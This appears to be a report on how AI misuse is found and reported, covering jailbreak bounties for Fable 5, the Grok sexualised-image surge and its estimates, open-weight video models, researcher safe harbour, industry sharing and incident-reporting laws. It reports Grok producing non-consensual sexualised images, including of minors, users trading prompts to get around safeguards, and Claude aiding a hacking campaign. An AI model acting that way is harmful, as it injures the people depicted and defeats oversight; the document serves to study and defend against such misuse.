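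SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that 10a Labs, an outside tester of Fable 5's safeguards, spent 20 hours trying to create ransomware and failed. The test used the less capable Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards added, so the model's own limits may have contributed to the failure.

Guru and colleagues' study could help testers decide what to imitate, but copying its percentages would be a mistake. A red team that divided its time in the same proportions would spend very little on moving between computers inside a network, which was rare but associated with higher risk. Testers can also imitate only attackers who have been caught. Those who had copied known novices would probably not have thought to imitate the working scientists who later got past Anthropic's biology filter, so a red team still needs people who invent attacks.

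When testers find a jailbreak, developers can also search their logs for signs that others have used it. After a researcher claimed to have broken Fable 5, Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable and that the rest contained only general, public information. According to the trade publication SecurityWeek, it also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had got around the safeguards to produce dangerous content. Such a search can help show whether a possible attack has led to actual misuse, but only in conversations the developer has stored.

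### What bounties have found

Anthropic has published figures from a public and a private bug bounty for Fable 5. Entrants in the public bounty made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, according to SC Media. They found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two jailbreaks that worked only on particular tasks, which Anthropic described as simpler and more dual-use. The private bounty received 2,000 submissions and produced no jailbreaks.

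The public total averages one attempt every 36 seconds, so many attempts were probably automated or small changes to earlier ones. A thousand hours is about six months of full-time work for one person, which a state agency could easily exceed. Amazon's researchers found their bypass within days of the release. Anthropic could still say that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but the bounty hadn't prepared it for a narrower finding that led to the model being offline for almost three weeks.

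OpenAI has published more about its prizes than about its results. In July 2026, it turned its biology bounty into a continuing private programme and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). In the announcement, OpenAI didn't report how many people had taken part, how long they had worked or what they had found. A larger prize may attract better attackers. Someone with a 1% chance of winning $25,000 would earn $250 on average, which is less than many security specialists charge for a day's work. If few skilled people enter, a bounty can end without a winner even when the safeguards are weak.

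Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes, so these companies have no comparable bounty results. Google argues that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, and it prefers people to report them inside its products.

Participants in OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology programmes must sign non-disclosure agreements. These keep dangerous prompts private while the developer repairs the model, but Anthropic's agreement also covers jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless Anthropic consents to disclosure. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks is open to anyone and requires no such agreement. Participants can publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, but the programme doesn't pay them.

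### When nobody finds a jailbreak

A developer can choose the testers, the scope and the definition of success, and then announce that its model passed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to understate the severity of what testers find, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, so he has both experience of the problem and an interest in how companies treat testers. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) similarly called outside reviews of the companies' risk evaluations "far from independent". Its next edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), found that the companies' safety frameworks still sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. The think tank CNAS (2026) wants the US government to assess the severity of new jailbreaks itself.

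Reassuring results can be worded narrowly. In its summary for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Critical is the top level of its scale, so the statement doesn't rule out a jailbreak rated high, the next level down.

The strongest argument for red teaming is that testers can find a weakness before anyone abuses it. Capability tests and refusal benchmarks also run before release, but they mostly measure how a model responds to prepared questions, while red teamers keep looking for questions those tests missed. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI says that its red teaming of GPT-5 and a separate test of models' willingness to persuade people led OpenAI and Google to fix problems.

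This argument is convincing for the weaknesses that testers find, but a failed search is reassuring only if readers know that the searchers were capable. FAR.AI's comparison helps because the same attacks that failed against Claude and GPT succeeded hundreds of times against Grok and Gemini, which shows that the toolkit worked. Even so, five days after the comparison was published, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a universal jailbreak had obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Bounty results would be easier to interpret if developers also reported how the same entrants did against an older model with known weaknesses.

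## Reports from victims, police, journalists and researchers

On 5 January 2026 a woman posted "Immediately delete this" on the social platform X about a sexualised image of herself that Grok, the chatbot built into X, had made and published without her permission. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) quoted her complaint in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. A victim usually has only the result, not the prompt that red teamers and reviewers start from.

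Outsiders can follow a picture or message after it leaves the chat, and they sometimes find abuse of models that no developer is monitoring. But they rarely know which account was responsible or what its owner typed.

### Where outsiders can report abuse

A chatbot's report button normally appears beside its reply, where only the person who asked for that reply can press it. The button helps a user who gets a disturbing answer by accident, but it rarely helps the target of a deepfake or a scam. Someone without an account can write to the developer's abuse mailbox, but often has only a picture or a few messages as evidence. The developer then has to work out whether its model produced them and find the matching conversation, if it kept one.

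X's users had a better option because Grok posted its images on the platform, where anyone could report them. British law requires platforms to make illegal content easy to report and to act on complaints. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), X has met targets for reviewing reports faster, but the regulator, Ofcom, still has serious concerns about how well X removes illegal hate and terrorist content.

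Analysts at child-safety hotlines can examine images that are illegal for other people to possess. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, which found that people had used Grok's standalone app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. Researchers could not have counted such images by monitoring Grok's public account on X.

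Hotlines' totals have risen steeply, but they are hard to interpret. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025, since updated) cites figures from two hotlines. Reports to the US clearinghouse NCMEC that involved generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. The IWF reported finding 26,362% more photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 than in 2024. NCMEC's count includes grooming guides and "nudify" apps as well as images, and better detection can also raise it. An increase from 10 videos to about 2,650 would be a rise of the size the IWF reported, and a percentage that large usually means that the first number was tiny. The IWF's percentage is good evidence that a new kind of abuse has arrived, but it is a poor measure of how much there is.

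Police can get evidence that nobody else has. A seized computer may hold the model, the prompts and the images together, even if the owner never used a hosted service. In early 2025 Europol announced 25 arrests in a case involving AI-generated child abuse material. But these investigations are slow, and a developer may first learn of one from the news.

### How the Grok images came to light

Journalists had warned about Grok well before January. By 20 November 2025, the technology site 404 Media had reported in a headline that Grok would "Remove Her Clothes" in public on X. The abuse surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who owns X and Grok's developer, shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. The developer was then called xAI, later became SpaceXAI and is now SpaceX Super Intelligence. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762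 in the previous nine days.

Women whose photographs Grok had sexualized were among the first to complain. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026) drew on their complaints and on requests that Grok had publicly fulfilled. On 2 January, Reuters journalists counted 102 attempts in ten minutes to get Grok to change people's clothing in photographs, but they couldn't determine the full scale of the misuse.

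On the same day, the nonprofit AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and 20,000 images that Grok had generated between 25 December and 1 January. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, used Google's Gemini model to describe each image and checked 100 of them by hand. About 53% of the images (52% is implied by the report's more detailed breakdown) showed people in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis, and 81% of those showed women. Gemini classified 2% of the images, or about 400, as showing someone aged 18 or younger. Bouchaud reviewed these by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal clothing. A few of the children in the generated images looked younger than five.

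A picture can't show whether the person in it consented, but the posts around it offer some evidence. In 97.5% of the replies that called on Grok, the writer wasn't the author of the original post. That figure covers every kind of request, including factual questions, so it can't be read as the share of undressing requests made without consent. Individual threads give clearer evidence. In one, a teenager had posted a photo of herself with a harmless request, and Grok complied when other users then told it to sexualise her.

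### Estimating how many there were

The first estimates of how many sexualised images Grok was producing were far too low. According to Indicator, the AI-detection company Copyleaks found roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the posts it observed on 31 December. A few days later, the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh analysed the images that Grok's account posted over 24 hours and found about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or undressed someone, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

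Oh also compared Grok with other sites. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) says that the other top five sites "averaged 79 new AI undressing images per hour". Grok made about 17 times as many as the five combined if 79 was the average for each site (395 in total), or about 85 times as many if 79 was their combined output.

Conger and colleagues got their total of 4.4 million images from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find images of women and the other to judge whether an image was sexual, and reviewed a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

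The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning research group, instead drew a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results. CCDH classed 12,995 images as sexualised, and it identified 101 sexualised images of children. Its published figures imply a total of about 4.62 million images, which gives

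all sexualised images: 12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

sexualised images of children: 101 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

| Counted by | Period | What it counted | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks | 31 December | Non-consensual sexualised images in the posts it observed | about 60 |
| Genevieve Oh | 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | about 6,700 |
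| New York Times | 31 December–8 January | Sexualised images of women | about 8,300 |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | about 11,400 |

Apart from Copyleaks' early figure, these estimates are within a factor of two of each other, which is close for teams that used different methods. The different dates explain little of the gap between 1.8 and 3.0 million. Applying CCDH's rate of 65% to the newspaper's 4.4 million images gives 2.9 million. If 81% of those showed women, as in Bouchaud's sample, about 2.3 million would remain. The other half a million is probably due to differences in what each team considered sexual. CCDH included images of anyone in swimwear or underwear.

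Each image in CCDH's sample represents about 231 images on X. The sample included only 101 images of children, so sampling error alone could put the true total of such images between about 19,000 and 28,000. Misjudging ages could shift the total further, since nobody can reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old in a generated picture. The sampling error for the overall total of 3.0 million is only about 30,000 in either direction, so that figure depends far more on which images the definition includes than on sampling error.

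### What xAI changed

The first public responses were dismissive. Musk posted laugh-cry emojis, and journalists who asked about the problem got the reply "legacy media lies", according to the Associated Press's *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026). Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) says the regulator contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later.

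On 8 January, eight days after the surge began, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January, X stopped all users from having the account edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, DW reported. X also promised to block such images in places where they are illegal.

These restrictions applied mainly where outsiders had been looking. Conger and colleagues found that the account then ignored most requests for images of people in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's app and website still let people make sexual content in private. After the restrictions, Reuters found that Grok still generated sexualised images even when users said the people in them hadn't consented. Journalists can test a private service with their own prompts, but they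 can't sample what other people make with it, so nobody could produce an estimate like CCDH's for the app.

Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia argued the 8 January restriction "simply made that generation profitable", while the company said it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. The dates don't support the claim of promptness very well, given how much had appeared in public by 2 January.

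xAI may simply have had too few people to respond. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. She also found that X's three annual risk reports to the EU never mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

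Regulators have more power than journalists to find out what happened inside the company, but they take longer. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open when the regulator updated it in October. Its main concrete result by then was that X had closed a gap in its age checks for pornography. Ofcom said this wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok.

### How incident databases repeat the news

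Incident databases collect individual cases so that researchers can look for patterns. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, and its editors group press reports of the same event into one entry. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds cases in news articles and uses AI to summarise them.

The summary in OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) describes all 3 million images as non-consensual. CCDH hadn't tested whether they were, and its analysis didn't take the prompts into account, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated and says it doesn't represent the organization's official views.

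Some reports misstate the same figures. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) says the period was eight days, but it was 11. Vergnolle cites "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but 23,000 is the middle of a range, and CCDH's category was sexualised images, some of which may not meet a legal definition of such material. The number now appears in lawsuits, news stories, an opinion piece and an incident database, and in every case it is based on the same 101 images.

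News coverage also determines which cases enter a database. Engadget's article names Taylor Swift, Kamala Harris and several other celebrities, but only 6% of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed a public figure whom Gemini recognised. If public figures made up 6% of all cases, and journalists reported one in ten of those cases and one in 1,000 of the rest, public figures would make up about 86% of the reported cases. A researcher who relied on the database would then conclude that deepfakes mainly affect famous people.

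The number of entries is also a poor measure of the scale of misuse, because a single incident can involve three million images or one forged video. Misuse that leaves no recognisable trace, such as a propagandist's use of a model to edit a work report, won't appear until a developer publishes it.

### Tracing open-weight models through public sites

For open-weight models, outsiders may be the only source of evidence, because the developer has no logs of private copies. Kamachee and colleagues looked for public traces left by users. They began with ten families of open-weight video generators on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Each had more than 10,000 downloads in the month before 8 October 2025. They then looked at more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, most of which offered no way to count anything. They chose six Reddit forums, three of them for sexual content,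 along with Civitai, where people share customised models, and an archive of material from Civitai.

For each model, they counted search results in sexual and in ordinary settings, then divided its share of the sexual results by its share of the ordinary ones. On Reddit, Alibaba's Wan 2.x had 40.08% of the sexual results and 15.79% of the ordinary ones:

40.08 / 15.79 ≈ 2.54

A ratio above 1 means that a model is more prominent in sexual settings than elsewhere.

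| Model | Reddit | Customised models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | no data |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |

Kamachee and colleagues conclude that people use all four models disproportionately for sexual content. The evidence is consistent only for Wan, since each of the others has a ratio above 1 on just one measure. Wan's ratio for videos was only 1.04, but it couldn't have exceeded 1.10 because Wan accounted for 90.62% of the ordinary videos on Civitai.

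Search results are also a rough measure of use, because a post complaining about a model counts as much as one showing off its output. The study also assumes that sexual content in general is a fair proxy for non-consensual sexual content. That seems reasonable for ranking models, but it can't show how many victims there are.

In November 2025, Kamachee and colleagues applied the same Reddit comparison to Grok Imagine, xAI's video generator, and got a ratio of 0.58, well below Wan's. Within weeks, X's users were making millions of sexualised images with Grok. The low ratio wasn't exactly wrong, because the study had measured video and the surge was in edited photos. But it reflected what enthusiasts on Reddit were discussing, and most of the people who misused Grok in January, which they could do by replying to a post, probably weren't enthusiasts.

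### What developers report about their safeguards

Kamachee and colleagues also read the technical reports and licences for the ten model families and wrote to the developers. Only the makers of CogVideoX replied. Two developers reported filtering sexual material out of the training data: Alibaba in one sentence, and the makers of CogVideoX in their email, which gave no details. Two reported testing whether the model could produce sexual content, and only the Cosmos report had as much as a paragraph about this. None reported training the model to suppress such content or releasing the model in stages. Five licences prohibited non-consensual sexual imagery, but this ban is hard to enforce against someone with a private copy of the model.

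When a technical report doesn't mention precautions, outsiders can't learn which ones work. The developer may still have taken some, and the researchers read only reports in English. Alibaba says that it filtered its training data, yet Wan was the most consistently popular of the ten for sexual content. Without details of the filter, outsiders can't tell whether it was too weak or whether users restored the ability through further training.

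Stable Diffusion, an older family of image generators, offers a better comparison. Stability AI trained version 1.x on loosely curated web data, filtered out adult material for version 2, and apparently included it again for a later version, SDXL. On Civitai, searches for three explicit terms returned at least 179,345 results for version 1 and 300,000 for SDXL, but 128 for version 2.

That contrast exaggerates the effect of the filter, because users also disliked version 2 for other reasons, complaining that it was poor at imitating celebrities and artists. For every 100 ordinary customised versions of version 1 on Civitai, there were 49 sexual ones. For version 2, there were 20. These ratios imply about 80 times as many ordinary customised versions of version 1 as of version 2. The number of sexual versions per 100 ordinary ones still fell by more than half.

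Public sites also show where abuse moves after someone restricts it. In May 2025, Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. Users then reuploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, where some stayed available for almost five months despite several requests to remove them. The developers of the original models would not have seen any of this in their own systems.

### What offenders say to each other

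People who make abusive images trade advice and services in forums and chat groups that researchers can read. ActiveFence, an online-safety company, found that threads about making non-consensual sexual images of private individuals rose by 400% between 2022 and 2023. Graphika, which studies online networks, found that 34 services offering such images had more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. It also counted at least a million users in 52 related Telegram groups. Kamachee and colleagues date the Telegram figure to September 2024, but the Graphika report they cite is from 2023.

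These figures measure interest and discussion. One seller can start ten threads, while someone who already has a working tool has little reason to post. A person can also belong to several Telegram groups or visit a site out of curiosity. To measure how far offenders have adopted AI, a researcher would need to sample threads on every subject, including the many that never mention AI. If only AI threads are counted, a rise could mean that offenders are changing their methods or that the forum is growing.

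Complaints in such communities may be more useful to a developer than the totals. One Reddit user wrote that people had "abandoned" Stable Diffusion 2.0 because it couldn't generate sexual content, which is informal evidence that the filter worked. Forums can also reveal failures early. Virginia's lawsuit alleges that users openly traded prompts to get around Grok's limits and that Musk's companies didn't promptly fix the weaknesses. If so, the developer could have found those weaknesses by reading public posts.

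### Reporting flaws and protecting researchers

Many software companies give outsiders who find a security hole a form to fill in, set a period for repairs and promise not to sue. AI developers have no process as uniform. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that several exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. A standard flaw report would state which product and version the reporter tested, how they reached it, what they asked for and how often it worked. It would also name the people the result could hurt and the rule it broke.

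The Grok case shows why such details matter. On 14 January, when X restricted the Grok account, it could have closed a report that read only "Grok undresses people", but one that listed the account, the app and the website separately would have stayed open. A common format would also let a researcher send the same report to every developer whose model might have the flaw.

Researchers take legal risks when they look for these problems. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over how it had collected data showing a rise in hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was still pending when CCDH published its Grok estimate. A smaller group might have decided not to study X again. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, from researching AI-generated sexual images on the platform.

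Testing a model directly can be even riskier for researchers. Grok's developer says its measures against users who try to break its safeguards to make non-consensual images include acting against their accounts and notifying the police. A researcher who tests those safeguards has to do much the same thing as these users, and the developer may not be able to tell them apart from the logs.

A safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to ban or sue researchers who follow agreed rules, would reduce this risk. The rules could include using only photos of consenting adults, stopping once the flaw is proved, and giving the developer time to fix it before publishing. However, a company can waive only its own claims. In many countries, making a sexual image of a child is a crime whatever the motive, so testing whether a model can produce one needs permission from lawmakers.

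Developers have reasons to be wary of inviting more reports. Some will be wrong, as Anthropic concluded about part of the claimed Fable 5 jailbreak. People may also file false reports to get a rival's account closed, or call themselves researchers only after the developer has caught them. AI makes plausible false reports easier to write. Reading 1,000 reports at 15 minutes each takes 250 hours, even if none is true.

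A standard form would help developers handle the volume of reports if it required an example that staff could reproduce in a few minutes. Safe-harbour rules would let a developer judge people by what they did instead of who they say they are. Even if someone with bad motives sends in a working example, the flaw is real and the developer needs to know about it.

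## Sharing between companies and reporting to governments

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concludes that the operation had apparently gone ahead without the company's model.

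The user's other reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and local copies of DeepSeek and Qwen, two families of Chinese open-weight models. Each company had only part of the evidence. OpenAI had the plan and the status reports. X, YouTube, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv had posts, and the user wrote that platforms had closed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. The makers of DeepSeek and Qwen would have had no record of what the local copies wrote. OpenAI found some of the posts by searching for a hashtag in the user's report, and saw that hardly anyone had viewed them.

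Evidence of fraud is spread across even more companies. In a romance scam that OpenAI traced to Cambodia, the scammers used ChatGPT to write social media ads for a fake dating service. The ads led young Indonesian men to an AI chatbot, which sent them on to Telegram, where other scammers talked them into making bank transfers. Judging by their prompts, the scammers were targeting hundreds of people at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI couldn't verify either figure, but the banks that handled the transfers could have checked the takings.

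### What companies can share

Companies can share anything from a single web address to a whole investigation. More context usually makes the material more useful to the recipient, but also reveals more about users and the sender's methods.

| Material | What the recipient can do with it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators of compromise, such as domains | Search its logs and block matches automatically | Attackers can replace them quickly |
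| Account identifiers, such as email addresses | Look for the same customer and review the account | They identify people, some of them innocent |
| Behaviour patterns | Write a detection rule without any names | A loose description also fits legitimate users |
| Prompts and jailbreaks | Test its own model and train classifiers | They can contain dangerous instructions or victims' names |
| Case files | Investigate its own part of the operation | They expose users, sources and methods |

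Security companies already exchange indicators in bulk because software can do the matching. Brown (2026) writes in *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More* that his company, Trinity Cyber, gives several thousand a week to the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group through which security companies share such data. Many indicators soon go out of date, but some remain useful. In May 2024 OpenAI exposed a website that published dissidents' personal details under the name "pro-Japan exhibition hall". The user who targeted Takaichi later described a site with the same name, which helped OpenAI link the user's reports to an older Chinese network.

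A matching email address or payment card should lead to a review, not an automatic ban. If six companies automatically banned everyone on each other's lists, one company's mistake could shut an innocent person out of six services, and that person would have to appeal six times. Sharing behaviour patterns carries less of this risk. For example, Anthropic observed hundreds of accounts sending versions of one prompt, and a rival could look for the same pattern without learning any customer's name.

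A model's output can also be worth sharing. A user connected to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, had ChatGPT write a set of comments on an article, and three Telegram channels then posted one each. Without OpenAI's information, Telegram would have seen only three channels linking to the same article, which is not very suspicious. OpenAI could see from its logs that the comments came from a single prompt.

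Recipients also need to know what to deal with first. The MITRE framework classifies attack techniques but doesn't rate how badly a safeguard has failed. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers, proposed a common rating for jailbreaks, modelled on the standard severity score for software flaws. The rating's criteria resemble those of the scale Anthropic had drafted with its partners.

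### Why file matching is hard to copy

The most successful sharing schemes on the internet deal with child abuse images and terrorist propaganda. When one company confirms that an image is illegal, it adds the image's perceptual hash to a shared database. The hash is a fingerprint that barely changes if someone resizes or compresses the file. Every other member can then recognise the image without anyone having to look at it again.

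This works because offenders reuse files. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that several hundred thousand abuse images have historically circulated repeatedly. The terrorism database run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism had more than 2.3 million hashes for 408,000 distinct items in early 2024.

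Prompts vary much more. A prompt with ten phrases that can each be worded three ways has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 versions, and an exact fingerprint of one won't match the others. A developer could compare meanings instead, as Clio does, but that would also match novelists, journalists and researchers who write about the same subject. And unlike an abuse image, which is illegal almost everywhere regardless of who has it, a request to translate a sales pitch is harmful only if the sender is a scammer.

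Companies can hash a generated image like any other file once it spreads, but someone has to find each new image first. Kelley and colleagues describe a day in 2023 when NCMEC received a million reports because of a single viral meme. NCMEC could handle them only because software grouped the copies. If each report had contained a different generated image, reviewing them at one a minute would have taken almost 17,000 hours.

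### The Frontier Model Forum and other private channels

The main arrangement for sharing information between AI developers is a voluntary agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's members signed in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can share information about weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, including details of threat actors; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

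The agreement also allows recipients to use the material only for safety and security purposes, such as improving detection, designing evaluations or training a model to fix a known safety gap. Without this limit, a company would have good reason to withhold its prompts from competitors, who might use them to improve their products.

Members have exchanged jailbreak collections and security vulnerabilities, according to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and computer security prompts that could serve either harmless or harmful purposes. The Forum, which the participating companies support, says the exchange has led to "concrete safety and security improvements". Neither document gives an example of a safeguard that changed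 or the number of items members shared, so outsiders have to rely on the Forum's account.

Much of the misuse developers find seems to fall outside the agreement, because the Forum defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them. The Cambodian scammers mostly used ordinary accounts to write and translate messages, and the user who targeted Takaichi asked for help with editing. The Forum argues that its narrow scope brings together the specialists who work on the most serious risks, and that participants would stop paying attention if they received too much low-value material. This scope is reasonable for jailbreaks and weapons, but it means influence operations and fraud need other channels.

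The Forum's membership also leaves gaps. Neither the maker of Grok nor the Chinese developers belong, so members can't see what abusers do after switching to those companies' models. In February the Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers, but its director still listed the same six members in June.

Companies also share directly with one another, as Microsoft and OpenAI did before their first joint disclosure in 2024. Two companies working on one case can exchange far more detail than they would give a larger group, but only if someone knows whom to contact. In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group associated with the chipmaker Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange that would reach more companies (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

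### Government channels in late 2026

American industries such as banking and health care have long had information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), where competitors exchange warnings about cyberattacks. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one devoted to AI. In February 2026, Nick Andersen of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told reporters that a draft memo was circulating among government departments and that there was no timeline, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A separate organisation at the Kennedy Space Center had already launched under the name AI-ISAC in October 2025.

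The government's later projects focus instead on software vulnerabilities. In July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share vulnerabilities that AI had found, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Another programme, Gold Eagle, is meant to coordinate the response to such flaws. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government had overstated what the programme could do, though it might help organisations decide what to patch first. Sharing information about software flaws helps defenders wherever an attack comes from, but it doesn't tell developers who is abusing their models.

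Developers can voluntarily share information with the US government. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told Congress that many already do so through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tested Fable 5's repaired safeguards. Meserole, who directs the Forum, wants officials to strengthen existing channels instead of building new ones. IT-ISAC, in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, likewise argues for using the existing information-sharing centres. Both organisations run such channels, so they have a stake in the answer, but they are probably right that trust takes time to build. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for a new AI threat fusion centre, an office where several agencies would combine what they know.

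On 12 November, a White House task force on AI also discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, but it adopted no rule, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). CISA, the agency with most of the relationships such a system would need, has been absent from public discussions of the task force. Experts interviewed in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) thought CISA's absence could make it harder to work with the companies that run critical infrastructure.

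### What developers have to report

Companies share information continuously and in several directions, while a report is a one-way notice to an authority after a particular event. The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law requiring developers of the most powerful models to send such notices.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" in the act; 2 to 15 days in the code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
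| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident, such as catastrophic harm, or injury or death after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Similar to California's | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, from January 2027 |

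The European code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the act. It allows two days for a first report on disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious security breach involving the model, 10 for a death and 15 for most other harm. A final report is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. Splitting the report this way partly addresses a complaint from the Forum, which warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have found the cause by then.

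California's definition of catastrophic harm is much narrower than the European list. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. California separately requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophic harm.

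Ordinary misuse rarely meets any of these tests. The campaign against Takaichi doesn't, and the Cambodian scam wouldn't unless a European authority treated the victims' losses as serious harm to property. When Anthropic's classifier blocked the chikungunya application, no harm had occurred, so there would have been nothing to report. Even GTG-1002, the espionage campaign in which Claude did much of the hacking, would not meet California's test unless it caused damage on a huge scale.

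The European test could cover some cases that California's would not. Sexualised images of real people might breach laws that protect fundamental rights, so a surge of them like Grok's could qualify. A shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge could also qualify if it happened in the EU and the developer found that its model had probably contributed to the deaths. In California, eight deaths would be too few, and a chatbot's conversations with a future attacker don't resemble any behaviour on the state's list.

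In Europe, the reporting deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved in a serious incident, so a developer that never investigates may never have a deadline to meet. To prevent this, the code calls on companies to look for such incidents in police and media reports, social media posts and incident databases, and to make it easy for others to notify them. It will still be difficult to prove that a company should have found something sooner.

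US law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) once they know about it. A single image is enough, which is a much lower threshold than for catastrophic incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore publish totals in the thousands for their NCMEC reports, while a year may pass without a catastrophic incident.

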